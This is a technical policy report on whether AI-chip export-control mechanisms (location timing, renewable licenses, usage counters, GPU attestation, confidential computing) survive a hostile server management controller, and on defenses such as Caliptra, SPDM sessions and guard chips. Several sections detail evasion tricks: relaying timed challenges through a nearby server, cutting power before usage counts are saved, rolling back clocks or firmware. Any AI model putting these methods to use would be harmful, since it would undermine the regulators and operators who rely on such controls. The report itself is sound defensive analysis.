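Most guarantees can survive a hostile BMC if the GPU signs its own messages, checks its own permissions and stops when permission runs out. The BMC cannot forge the GPU's signature without the GPU's key. But it can still switch the GPU off, and the server can delay or discard any message, so nobody can guarantee that a chip's reply will arrive. The guarantees therefore depend heavily on what the regulator and the chip do when a message fails to arrive.

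The test for each guarantee assumes that an attacker or owner fully controls the BMC, including its firmware, while the GPU's keys stay secret and its signature checks work. Anyone who controls a BMC can usually take over the host, so the test also treats the host, the HMC and the network connection as hostile. The table shows whether the attacker or owner could stop each guarantee from working, delay it, feed it false information or forge its result. D marks what people have done on real servers, I marks what follows from public documents or designs, and U marks what those documents leave open.

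| Guarantee | Stop it | Delay it | Feed it false input | Forge its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of location | Yes, by switching the server off (D) | Yes, but the chip then looks farther away (I) | No, an altered challenge gets a useless reply (I) | No, if the GPU signs the timed reply (I); unclear for NVIDIA's software (U) |
| License the chip must renew | No, the chip stops instead (I) | No, a late license only stops the chip sooner (I) | Yes, if the chip gets the date from the server (I) | No (I) |
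| Record of use | Yes, by switching the server off (D) | Yes (I) | Perhaps, by resetting the counter (U) | No, if the GPU signs the total (I) |
| Workload attestation | Yes, by switching the server off (D) | Yes (I) | No, if the verifier checks the CPU's and GPU's reports together (I) | No (I) |
| Limit on links | Depends on who may change the setting (U) | Yes, by holding back a stricter list (I) | No, if the regulator signs the list (I) | No, if chips identify each other with secret keys (I) |
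| Command to stop | Yes, by blocking the command (I) | Yes (I) | No, a fake command has no valid signature (I) | No, if the GPU signs its confirmation (I) |
| Confidential computing | Yes, by switching the server off (D) | Yes (I) | No (I) | No (I) |

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether these guarantees hold against a hostile BMC on a current AI server, and several of them exist only as designs. The D entries all refer to the ordinary off switch.

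### Timing a chip's reply

A landmark's distance limit depends on the signal speed used in the calculation. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses a signal speed of about 200,000 kilometers a second, which is two-thirds of the speed of light and typical of optical fiber. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

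If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers away.

Suppose a regulator accepts only replies that arrive within 10 milliseconds. The table shows what a hostile BMC could do by adding delay, for example by holding back a message that passes through it. The table leaves out delays from indirect internet routes and the time the GPU takes to sign.

| True distance | Fastest possible reply | Delay added | Time measured | Chip is within | Accepted? |
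|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 4 ms | None | 4 ms | 400 km | Yes |
| 400 km | 4 ms | 16 ms | 20 ms | 2,000 km | No |
| 3,000 km | 30 ms | None | 30 ms | 3,000 km | No |
| 3,000 km | 30 ms | 10 ms | 40 ms | 4,000 km | No |

The BMC can make a nearby chip fail the test by delaying its reply, but it cannot help the distant chip pass, because the signal needs 30 milliseconds for the trip. Delay also weakens the proof of location, since a reply that takes 20 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 2,000 kilometers, which may include a forbidden country. IAPS therefore suggests a fixed time limit.

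A chip in its permitted location can also reply late. IAPS found that a message's round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul. A landmark can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest result, which removes random delays but not a delay that the BMC adds every time. The regulator would then have to work out whether a slow reply came from a bad route or a dishonest owner.

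Checking a GPU's location near a border leaves little room for timing error. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometers from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the GPU's reply arrived in under one millisecond. Each extra millisecond, including any time the GPU spends signing, adds another 100 kilometers to the radius in which the GPU could be.

Some schemes estimate a chip's most likely position from several landmarks instead of using only its greatest possible distance from them. These schemes are easier to fool, because an owner can delay the replies to some landmarks more than others. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS cites, Gill and colleagues moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometers this way, with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection. A regulator who only wants to know whether a chip is outside a forbidden country can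 use the distance limit, which delays cannot shrink.

### Making a distant chip look near

An owner can also try to make replies faster, though the BMC doesn't help with this. IAPS considers dark fiber, unused optical cable that a customer can rent privately, and estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. A private line avoids the internet's detours and congestion, but its signal still travels at about 200,000 kilometers a second. An owner could therefore use one to defeat a scheme that assumes ordinary internet delays, but not one that uses the physical limit for fiber.

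Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 kilometers a second, so a chip with a radio link could be 1,500 kilometers away and still answer in 10 milliseconds. If the regulator calculated distance using the speed of light in a vacuum, no owner could make a chip seem closer than it is. But more chips with honest owners would then fail the check, because their connections are much slower than that. IAPS thinks this could happen in more than half of cases.

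A more practical way to cheat is to have another machine answer. An anonymous implementation note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, says that most GPUs cannot carry out the exchange with a landmark themselves, so a CPU has to do it. It says the CPU should only pass on messages the GPU has signed and must not be able to copy or remotely use the GPU's credentials.

For the timing to show where the GPU is, the GPU has to sign the landmark's challenge while the landmark's timer is running. If the landmark instead timed an ordinary reply from the CPU and asked for the GPU's signature afterwards, the owner could put a cheap server next to the landmark and the GPU 3,000 kilometers away. The server would answer the timed message at once, then forward the signature request to the GPU. Both answers would be genuine, but the timing would show only where the server was.

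A full attestation report is too slow for that. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a protected Intel machine with an NVIDIA H200, including verification. With a reply that slow, the GPU could be about 116,000 kilometers away at the speed of signals in fiber, which is nearly three times the Earth's circumference. The GPU would need a separate, much faster way to sign a short message.

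Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think a firmware update could give each chip a secret key and a small interface for answering the landmarks that time its replies. They report that somebody has built a rudimentary version for the H100, so timing a real AI chip is possible. They do not report a test against an owner who controlled the server.

It is less clear how NVIDIA's own optional location software works. NVIDIA has since released a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which is apparently the same product. Its agent runs on the host, collects GPU-signed evidence and sends it to NVIDIA for checking, daily or on demand. This should expose a fake GPU or altered firmware. But NVIDIA's announcement does not describe a timed reply signed by the GPU, and without one an owner could run the agent in one country and the GPU in another.

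Avellar and Grunewald also point out that a chip cannot respond to a check while it is in a crate or a warehouse. An owner who wants to hide a working chip could claim it was in storage, or switch it off through the BMC whenever a check was due. The regulator would need a rule for how long a chip may go without responding before someone must inspect it in person.

### Withholding a license

A license that the chip must keep renewing better survives a compromised controller, because the owner gains nothing by blocking messages. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the clearest example. Each security block on the chip generates a random number, and the authority signs a license for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the circuit it controls.

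Suppose a license allows 24 hours of work. If the BMC discards the next license, the chip stops when those 24 hours run out. If the BMC restarts the server after 10 hours, the chip stops at once, because its allowance resets to zero whenever it powers on. Resending the old license does not work either, because the block has generated a new random number. These numbers are long enough that a repeat is extremely unlikely, even across a million chips over five years.

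This design fails closed, meaning that the chip stops when something goes wrong. Petrie treats everything outside the security block as untrusted, which would include the BMC. The design should therefore survive a hostile BMC, but nobody has built it yet.

### Resets, clocks and saved counts

Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, could reach existing chips sooner but is more exposed to the BMC. The chip stores licenses in permanent memory, so it can restart without contacting the regulator. It must also preserve its record of used licenses through every power cut.

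If a chip saves its usage count once an hour and its server takes 10 minutes to restart, the owner could tell the BMC to cut the power after 59 minutes, just before each save. The GPU would then work for 59 of every 69 minutes, or 86 percent of the time, and the saved count would never change. The hourly restarts would be only a nuisance, because training programs regularly save their progress anyway. If the chip saved its count every minute, the same trick would give the owner less than one minute of work in every 11.

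The chip could prevent this by marking a license as used before starting work. Any owner whose power was cut would then lose the rest of that license, including honest owners with unreliable electricity. Petrie suggests storing several licenses on the chip to avoid unnecessary interruptions, which would also help after a power cut.

If the chip kept its record in a separate flash chip on the board, the owner could copy the contents, use up a license and then restore the old contents. A signature would not prevent this, because the old record was genuine when the chip wrote it. Preventing it would require a counter inside the GPU that can only go up.

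One-way fuses would provide such a counter, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* includes a version that uses them. But burning a fuse takes a high voltage from outside the security block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable that supply, so the chip would have to refuse to work whenever it could not record a license as used.

If a license expired on a date such as December 31, a chip that got the date from the server would accept whatever the BMC or host supplied. The owner could use one license forever by setting the server's clock back. Petrie's earlier design avoids this by counting the chip's own clock cycles. If the BMC lowers the GPU's power limit, the clock slows and the license lasts longer, but the owner gets about the same amount of work out of it.

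Records of use have the same weakness as saved counts. The BMC cannot alter a total that the GPU has signed, but if the counter resets to zero at each restart, a genuine signed total will still leave out all use before the latest restart.

### What a GPU's attestation report covers

Attestation is the guarantee with the most public detail, largely thanks to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA has published little about how the system works inside, so they pieced it together from its open-source drivers, its patents and experiments on a server with eight H100s. They describe roughly these steps:

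1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory and signs a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, called the attestation key.
3. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key back to NVIDIA and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
4. The GPU sends a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 records, each with a hash of something such as a piece of firmware or a setting, and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS.
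5. The verifier compares the hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes for those versions. If one does not match, the GPU fails.

A BMC that passes along the GPU's report cannot change it unnoticed, but it could resend an old report unless the verifier's request contains a fresh random number that the new report must include. In the setup Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier runs in a protected environment on the host's CPU. It gets the report from the GPU through NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the same environment, so the report does not pass through the BMC.

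The GPU's attestation report describes the GPU and omits most of the server. It does not show which firmware the BMC or HMC runs, who controls the GPU's power supply, or where the machine is. A GPU could therefore pass every check while a hostile BMC reported false temperatures for it.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses attestation's lack of location information with a system that ties the attestation of a customer's software to a signed record of how the data center's machine started. An attacker then cannot pass off a machine elsewhere as the approved one. This would help a customer who trusts the data center, but it would help a regulator much less if the data center's owner were the one trying to cheat.

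Verifiers can also be incomplete. In the *EnclaveX* experiment, the verification software recognized only some of the H200's measurements and checked only those. A regulator would need to know which measurements a "pass" covered, because the unchecked ones could include the measurement of a setting that limits the chip.

### Does confidential computing protect against the BMC?

NVIDIA's confidential computing is meant to let a customer rent a GPU without trusting the company that runs the server. The customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. The GPU has its own protected memory, and the virtual machine and GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

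According to Gu and colleagues, the system's threat model includes an attacker who may control the host's operating system, use the BMC to change the GPU's settings, and install different firmware on the GPU. The BMC is therefore not among the trusted components, which include the GPU, the CPU's protections, and the customer's virtual machine. The system is meant to guarantee secrecy and correctness but not availability, so switching the server off does not break the guarantee.

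Gu and colleagues tested part of this from the host by trying to read the H100's control registers, small memory locations that hold its settings and status. With confidential computing off, about 8 percent of the readings contained data. With it on, 99.78 percent came back as zero, and 1,042 locations, or 0.02 percent, still contained data. NVIDIA has not published what those locations are for. The test did not cover the BMC's separate route to the GPU through the HMC.

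They also found leaks in the traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The contents of commands were encrypted, but some of the labels and pointers around them were not. An attacker on the host could watch which commands were active, and might be able to repeat, skip or reorder some of them. A BMC could attempt the same if it can write to the host's memory or if it takes over the host first. Gu and colleagues reported the problems to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the labels as well.

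NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for the H100 encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs, because encryption would slow them down. Someone who controlled the switches linking the GPUs could read or alter the unencrypted data. The BMC delivers the switches' firmware, but an attacker who controlled the BMC would still have to bypass NVIDIA's signature checks to change the firmware. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links between GPUs too, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

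Confidential computing protects the customer from the server's owner, but in chip governance the customer may be the one breaking the rule, so a regulator cannot trust everything the customer trusts. Gu and colleagues note that the customer's virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU. The regulator would therefore need to check the CPU's report as well as the GPU's, because the CPU's report shows what software the virtual machine started with. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a verifier checking both reports together.

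The owner can also leave confidential computing off, since most GPU work doesn't need it. A regulator relying on it would have to require it and treat any chip running without it as unverified.

### If older firmware still works

So far the GPU's own protections have been sound. The protection against rollback is probably the first one to doubt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100 appears to have some, but that it is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be needed.

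If an owner rolls a chip back to firmware that predates a rule, detection depends on the regulator contacting the chip regularly. The attestation report would show the old version, and because the attestation key depends on the firmware, the old firmware could not sign as the new version.

An offline license has no such verifier. The regulator could demand an attestation report with every license request, but a chip running old firmware without a license check never needs a license. The regulator would see only that the customer had stopped requesting licenses, which could also mean that the chips had broken or gone into storage. Petrie's security blocks would not have this problem because they are circuits with the regulator's public key built in, so there is no older version to install.

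### If the GPU's firmware has a flaw

A flaw in the GPU's current firmware could be worse than rollback. Attestation measures firmware as it loads, so if an attacker uses the flaw to change the running program, the report can still list genuine firmware. The attacker might then reset a counter, skip a license check or sign a false total.

The damage would depend on which part of the GPU had the flaw. Gu and colleagues conclude that only one processor inside the GPU, called SEC2, can read the GPU's factory key. A flaw elsewhere might let an attacker misuse the chip until NVIDIA fixed the firmware and verifiers stopped accepting the old version. If the factory key leaked, NVIDIA would have to revoke the chip's certificate, because the key is fixed in the hardware and an update could not replace it.

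Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, worry that someone with physical access could extract these keys, so they propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences between chips instead. In small tests, their method recognized the same GPU with up to 100 percent accuracy. In practice, it would have to work among many thousands of chips of the same model and against owners trying to imitate another chip.

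*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) combines a fingerprint of this kind with timed messages to landmarks. It uses the timing mainly to reject false claims, such as a cloud company's claim that a GPU is in one region when the reply arrived too quickly for the GPU to be there. This is a more modest aim than locating the chip, and internet detours interfere with it less because they can hide a false claim but cannot make a true one look false.

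### If the host enforces the rule

Some rules might not involve the GPU's own checks. Newsroom America reports that the Chip Security Act, as drafted, would let companies track chips through inspections, "company attestations" or location signals. A company attestation is presumably a statement by the company rather than a signed report from a GPU. A location program that ran only on the host might also be enough to comply.

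A hostile BMC easily defeats a program like that. Through it, the owner can start the server from a different disk that lacks the program, or change what the program reports. Neither attack requires a flaw in the GPU, and the GPU's signature checks do not help because the program never uses them.

As a middle course, the monitoring program could run inside a confidential virtual machine. The CPU's report would then show that the right program had started, and the BMC should not be able to alter it unnoticed. But the owner could still use the same GPU for other work at another time, without the monitor. To prevent that, the GPU would have to operate only while an approved program was running, so enforcement would again depend on the GPU.

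### Disabling somebody else's chips

A compromised BMC can also harm owners who follow the rules. An outsider who takes over the BMCs in a data center can switch off every server, and no GPU signature or license prevents this. There appears to be no public case of this happening at an AI data center.

Chip-level rules could make such an attack more damaging. Petrie wants to ensure that nobody can misuse the security blocks to stop legitimate work. In case chips lose contact with the authority that issues licenses, Petrie proposes making each license last for days, to leave time to restore the connection. This works if only the network fails, but an attacker who controls the BMCs could also restart the servers, which would set every allowance back to zero. The chips would then need new licenses immediately, however long the old ones had left.

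A site with 1,000 eight-GPU servers and 10,000 security blocks on each GPU would need 80 million licenses after a single restart. At 64 bytes each, a typical size for a signature, the licenses would take up about 5 gigabytes, so somebody could carry them in on a memory stick, as Petrie suggests for emergencies. But each license matches a random number that a block generates after it starts, so another restart would make them all useless. The owner would have to regain control of the BMCs before delivering the licenses.

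Licenses stored on the chip, as in Petrie's earlier design, would let an honest site restart without waiting for anyone, but they also bring back the problem of saved counts and power cuts. Unless designers find a way to store a small emergency allowance safely, they have to choose between a chip that its owner can cheat more easily and one that an outsider can keep switched off more easily.

Location checks carry a similar risk if failing one disables the chip. An attacker who used the BMC to delay or block replies could make an honest owner's chips look as if they had moved, and they would be disabled under the regulator's rule. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before acting, and notes that most attacks that flood a network with traffic last only hours. An intruder in a BMC could stay much longer, so a regulator would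 be wise to contact the owner before disabling anything.

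## How can chip guarantees be made independent of the management controller?

A guarantee depends least on the BMC when the GPU makes every check itself and the BMC only carries messages and switches the power. Some cloud companies already design servers on this principle to protect their customers' data. In *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Google (2024) treats the chip package as the security perimeter and distrusts everything outside it, including cables, connectors and the wiring on circuit boards.

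Other defenses protect the BMC itself or limit who can reach it:

| Defense | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks and version counters in the GPU | Altered or outdated GPU firmware | Flaws in the current firmware | No return to an older version that worked better |
| Encrypted session ending in the GPU | A BMC that reads or changes messages | Blocked messages | More keys and firmware to maintain |
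| Guard chip for the BMC | Altered BMC firmware | Flaws in genuine firmware | Another chip on every board |
| BMC firmware in the attestation report | Hidden changes to that firmware | Changes made after it starts | Published reference values for every release |
| Replaceable BMC module | A BMC that nobody can easily examine or replace | An owner who swaps it back | A standard connector on each server |
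| Smaller controller | Flaws in features it no longer has | Misuse of the features it keeps | Custom design and fewer remote tools |
| Closed network, no IPMI, quick patches | Many outside intruders | Anyone with a valid login | Staff time |
| Seals, inspections and separate meters | Quiet tampering by the owner | A state that can defeat the seals | Access for inspectors and slower repairs |

None of these takes away the BMC's off switch, so a chip-level guarantee still has to fail closed.

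### Version checks and counters

The H100 already checks its firmware's signature, but blocking a return to older versions also requires a minimum version number stored in fuses. NVIDIA's public manuals do not describe such a minimum for its GPUs. A chip has a limited number of fuses. If a GPU had 64 for this purpose and used one for each increase, its maker could raise the minimum every month for a little over five years.

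A minimum version also has a drawback for honest operators, who cannot return to anything below it if a new release makes their machines crash. Google accepts this in its own data centers, where its Titan security chips refuse firmware that the company has revoked. One reason it gives is that this prevents people from accidentally reinstalling buggy old firmware.

A count of work done or licenses used changes too often to store in fuses. Some flash chips offer an alternative, a replay-protected counter that can only go up. The GPU shares a secret key with the flash chip, so it can verify that a counter reading is genuine. Suppose the GPU raises the counter to 42 and writes 42 into its saved record. If the owner later restores an old copy of the record marked 41, the GPU detects the mismatch and rejects the copy. Two Microsoft engineers presented a way to install the keys for such flash chips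 at an April 2026 conference, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2026), an industry group for open chip designs.

The counter does not protect against well-timed power cuts, so the GPU would still have to mark a license as used before starting the work.

### Encrypted sessions that end in the GPU

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), another DMTF standard, lets two parties set up an encrypted session over connections that neither trusts. Between a remote verifier and a GPU, it would work roughly like this:

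1. The verifier asks for the GPU's certificates and follows them back to the maker.
2. The two sides exchange fresh random numbers and the public halves of a new key.
3. The GPU signs the whole exchange with its own secret key.
4. Both sides compute the same session key and encrypt everything they send afterwards.
5. The verifier requests the GPU's measurements, or sends it instructions, inside the session.

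The BMC can carry all these messages without learning the session key. The verifier picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ, and the GPU picks *b* and sends gᵇ, where g is a public value. Each side then combines its own secret with what it received:

shared secret = (gᵇ)ᵃ = (gᵃ)ᵇ = gᵃᵇ

The BMC sees gᵃ and gᵇ, but SPDM's arithmetic makes it impractical to work out *a*, *b* or gᵃᵇ from them. The BMC could try to intercept the exchange by substituting its own values, but the GPU's signature covers the values it actually sent and received, so the verifier would notice.

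This protection depends on where the session terminates. Inside a server, the BMC often opens SPDM sessions to check the other components, and it can then read everything in them. The H100's confidential computing avoids this by running the session between the GPU and a driver in the customer's protected virtual machine. NVIDIA has also described extending attestation to the out-of-band route, in a June 2026 talk listed by the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference. A regulator using that route would need to know whether the session terminates in the GPU or in the BMC.

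The GPU must also reject the same instruction if it arrives outside the SPDM session. If an ordinary management command could also raise a chip's link cap, encrypting the regulator's instruction would not protect the cap. SPDM lets a device demand the other side's certificate, so a GPU could accept such instructions only from the regulator.

Engineers at Google and AMD are working on a related addition that would let data-center operators and their customers install their own certificates on a chip, alongside the maker's. According to the CHIPS Alliance (2026), the chip ties each new key to its existing identity and current firmware. The method currently uses messages that each maker defines, and its designers expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5. A regulator could perhaps use the same method to certify every registered chip, without asking NVIDIA to confirm each one.

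### Caliptra

Each chip maker has traditionally built its own root of trust, which outsiders largely have to trust without being able to check. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra as an open alternative. It is a small block of circuitry, with its own processor and firmware, that a company can build into a CPU, GPU or storage chip. Anyone can read the design and use it for free.

According to CHIPS Alliance's conference slides, *Caliptra* (2025), version 1.0 of Caliptra gives a chip an identity, records measurements of its firmware and signs reports. The chip's older root of trust can start alongside Caliptra, check the firmware and send Caliptra the measurements. A flaw in the older part could therefore put false measurements into a properly signed report. Version 2.0 adds secure boot and a second small processor, which lets a company build the whole root of trust from Caliptra.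 A regulator would need to know which arrangement a chip uses.

Putting the root of trust inside the chip also protects against devices added to the board. Google points out that an attacker can get around a separate security chip by tampering with the slow wires that carry firmware, much as Hudson's implant did with a BMC. Caliptra checks the firmware after it crosses those wires. But it cannot detect flaws in correctly signed firmware, and it does not control the GPU's power supply.

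Newer versions of Caliptra can also receive a chip's firmware at every start instead of reading it from the chip's own flash memory. The chip then has no flash for an owner to rewrite, but whatever supplies the firmware, which could be the BMC, determines which version is loaded each time. Setting a minimum firmware version would therefore be even more important for such a chip than for one that stores its own firmware.

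In the Caliptra specification, the CHIPS Alliance expects the block to use very little energy because its processor is idle most of the time. The larger expense is designing it into a chip and auditing the result. Companies that want to use the Caliptra name go through an audit of their hardware design and firmware, but the CHIPS Alliance was still only exploring a certification program in *Our Vision and Priorities for 2026*. Confirming that the factory followed the open design would also require someone to examine finished chips.

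### Which AI chips ship with Caliptra?

As of December 2026, no company appears to have publicly named an AI chip that ships with Caliptra. After Caliptra 2.1 came out in October 2025, the market research firm ABI Research found that no vendor had yet announced a product line with it, and expected progress to speed up in 2026. In January 2026, *CHIPS Alliance 2025* (Mains, 2026) reported "widespread adoption" in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, but did not name any products.

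NVIDIA helped found the project, but ABI Research describes the root of trust in its GPUs as NVIDIA's own design. Jon Peddie Research reports that AMD's MI455X, launched in 2026, has a "silicon root of trust" and supports SPDM. AMD (2026) also advertises secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs. Neither description mentions Caliptra.

Google is the most likely exception. Google (2025) lists an "integrated root-of-trust" in Ironwood, one of its own AI chips, without naming the design. But its description of the Titanium architecture includes Caliptra and gives CPUs, GPUs and Google's TPUs as examples of the chips it protects. This suggests at least some of Google's chips have Caliptra or will get it, though Google does not say which.

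### A guard chip for the BMC

In 2018 the US standards agency NIST published SP 800-193, a guide to making firmware resilient. It recommends that devices protect their firmware from unauthorized changes, detect changes that happen anyway, and recover by restoring a good copy. An ordinary signature check covers only part of this, because a server that detects bad firmware and refuses to start may still need a technician to restore it.

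A separate guard chip can do all three. Google places its Titan chip between the BMC and the flash memory that holds the BMC's firmware, and between the CPU and its firmware flash. The chip has dedicated power circuits, so a fault elsewhere on the board is less likely to disable it. Google says its latest designs can rebuild an entire machine from one working Titan chip. NVIDIA places its external root-of-trust chips in a similar position on its boards.

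A guard chip of this kind should have stopped iLOBleed, which stayed on HPE servers by faking firmware updates. The chip would not stop an attacker who used a flaw in genuine firmware. It can also miss altered code if it checks too little, as Supermicro's failed firmware checks showed.

Another limit is that Google controls the keys that determine what its machines may run. This makes sense for a company guarding against thieves and dishonest employees, but a cloud company with the same control could approve altered firmware that makes its BMCs send false readings, and the guard chip would accept it.

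### Adding the BMC to the attestation report

A verifier could reject a server unless both the GPU and the BMC send acceptable signed reports. Intel (2026) already offers a service that attests a protected virtual machine and NVIDIA GPUs together, and a similar service could add the BMC. The BMC's report would have to come from its guard chip or another protected component, because altered firmware could falsely report that it is genuine. In the switch trays of GB200 racks, NVIDIA keeps each attestation key in a root of trust or a TPM (a standard security chip), where only the component that signs the report can use it.

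BMC firmware is hard to check because each server maker has its own version. At present, makers sign and measure it as one large block, so changing a single program changes the measurement of the whole. In a talk for an October 2026 conference, Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense proposed measuring each software package separately, according to the CHIPS Alliance. They combine the measurements in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs until one value, the root, remains. For four packages with hashes h₁ to h₄:

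root = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

To prove that package 3 is in the firmware, the server supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). The verifier hashes package 3, combines that hash with the two supplied values and compares the result with the signed root. The number of supplied hashes grows as log₂ of the number of packages, so firmware with 1,024 packages needs ten, or 320 bytes at 32 bytes each. An auditor could then check the program that reports GPU power on many different BMCs without approving every maker's complete firmware. But a program in another package could interfere with the readings if it had enough privileges.

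Even an accurate report covers only what the BMC loaded. A program planted in restored settings, like the one Moore's team demonstrated, might not be in any measured package. The verifier also needs evidence that the BMC and the GPU are in the same server. Otherwise an owner could forward the BMC's part of the check to an unaltered server. A register of serial numbers would not prevent this, because the owner could move the parts after registering them.

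### Replaceable modules

The Open Compute Project's DC-SCM standard puts the BMC and its security hardware on a plug-in card, so operators can repair or upgrade them without replacing the motherboard. An inspector could also remove the card and read its flash memory on trusted equipment, instead of relying on the BMC's own reports.

Engineers from AMD, Google and the firmware company 9elements have demonstrated a standard connector that attaches a root-of-trust module to a DC-SCM card. The connector is part of OpenPRoT, an open-source firmware project for guard chips that was still in its architecture phase in early 2026. European researchers are also working on a DC-SCM card based on Caliptra. With a separate guard module, the owner could perhaps choose the BMC while a regulator chose the chip that checks it.

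Even so, the owner could swap a trusted card back out, and the card would still depend on the HMC for information about the GPUs.

### Smaller controllers

Oxide Computer Company, an American maker of rack-sized cloud computers, dropped the conventional BMC. Its servers instead have a "service processor", a microcontroller too small to run Linux, and a separate root-of-trust chip. The service processor runs Hubris, a small open-source operating system that Oxide wrote in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. The processor can still turn the server on and off, monitor its temperatures and connect to its text console. It has no AMI firmware, and no web page or virtual video screen where an attacker could look for flaws.

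Oxide could do this because it designs the whole rack, including the software that talks to the controller. A company that buys servers from several makers would find it much harder. Oxide also developed the design for general-purpose CPU servers, so it is unclear how well such a small controller would manage eight GPUs and their cooling.

Axiado, an American chip company, takes nearly the opposite approach. Byrne's *Axiado Rethinks Server Security, Control* describes a chip that combines a BMC, a TPM and a root of trust with AI circuits for monitoring the server's health. Axiado now offers Caliptra as an option in the chip. Combining the parts leaves fewer exposed wires between them, but one serious flaw could affect more functions. Google's rule against giving a single component several critical responsibilities is a good argument for keeping the parts separate.

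Oxide's approach is better protection against intruders, because a controller with fewer features has fewer potential flaws. It does less to restrain an owner. If the owner can install its own firmware, a small controller can send false readings as easily as a large one.

### Networks, IPMI and patches

The US government has given much the same advice about BMCs for over a decade. In 2013, CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* recommended limiting IPMI to particular addresses, preferably on a separate part of the network. In June 2023, the NSA and CISA jointly advised operators to strengthen BMC passwords and settings, install updates, monitor the firmware's integrity and isolate BMCs on their own virtual network. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said organizations frequently overlooked these defenses.

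Separate networks work well against attackers on the internet, but not against an intruder who already controls a host and uses MegaRAC flaws like those in Eclypsium's *Lights Out Forever*. A BMC can also connect two networks that its owner meant to keep apart, and runZero warns that the flaws it recently found may let attackers cross between them. Operators therefore also need to restrict the host's access to the BMC and limit connections between BMCs.

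Disabling IPMI stops the leak of password hashes. Choosing unusual account names is a poor substitute, because in the MegaRAC firmware that NVIDIA tested, small differences in response time revealed which names existed. Old scripts and tools stop working when IPMI is turned off, so staff have to move them to Redfish. Google has already made a similar change. While its machines are on, its BMCs accept only two encrypted protocols, TLS and Google's own ALTS.

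NVIDIA also advises operators to include BMC events in their security monitoring and to require standard memory protections from firmware suppliers. Large buyers can write that requirement into a contract, but small buyers may have to accept what is available.

### CISA's directives

CISA (2023) issued directive BOD 23-02 the day before the joint guidance came out. It requires federal civilian agencies to take management interfaces off the internet or protect them with "zero-trust" controls, which check every request, even from inside the network.

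On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, which requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allows them to defer others. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for the US government, lists four factors that determine a flaw's priority: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. According to Inside Privacy, CISA issued the directive partly because AI is increasing the number of flaws people find and shortening the time before attackers use them.

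VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. They had 21 days to fix CVE-2024-54085 after it entered CISA's catalog of exploited flaws in 2025. Public exposure is one factor in setting the deadline, so a flaw in a BMC on a closed network could get a later deadline than the same flaw in one exposed to the internet. This is reasonable if the network really is closed, but an operator who is wrong about that could leave unpatched for longer a flaw that gives attackers full control of the server.

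The directive does not apply directly to private AI companies. It does not bind federal contractors either, according to the law firm Wiley in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), although agencies must review their contracts with those contractors. Cloud companies that sell through FedRAMP must adopt matching rules by December 7, 2026.

Shorter deadlines may be hard to meet. Tenable cites a Verizon report that found organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. BMC fixes are likely to be slower than most because they have to pass through several companies and operators may have to interrupt long training runs to install them.

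### An owner who breaks the rules

These operating measures work best against the outside intruder, one of the four kinds of adversary. They do little to restrain an owner, who holds the passwords and runs the network. A closed management network may even block a regulator's remote checks as well as intruders.

The owner also has physical access to the hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (October 2025) acknowledged that researchers had placed a device on a server's memory connection and compromised the secrecy of data encrypted by AMD's confidential computing. AMD does not plan to fix this because it never meant that protection to withstand physical attacks. A cloud customer can often accept this limit because the data center has guards and locked doors, but these reassure a regulator less because the guards work for the owner.

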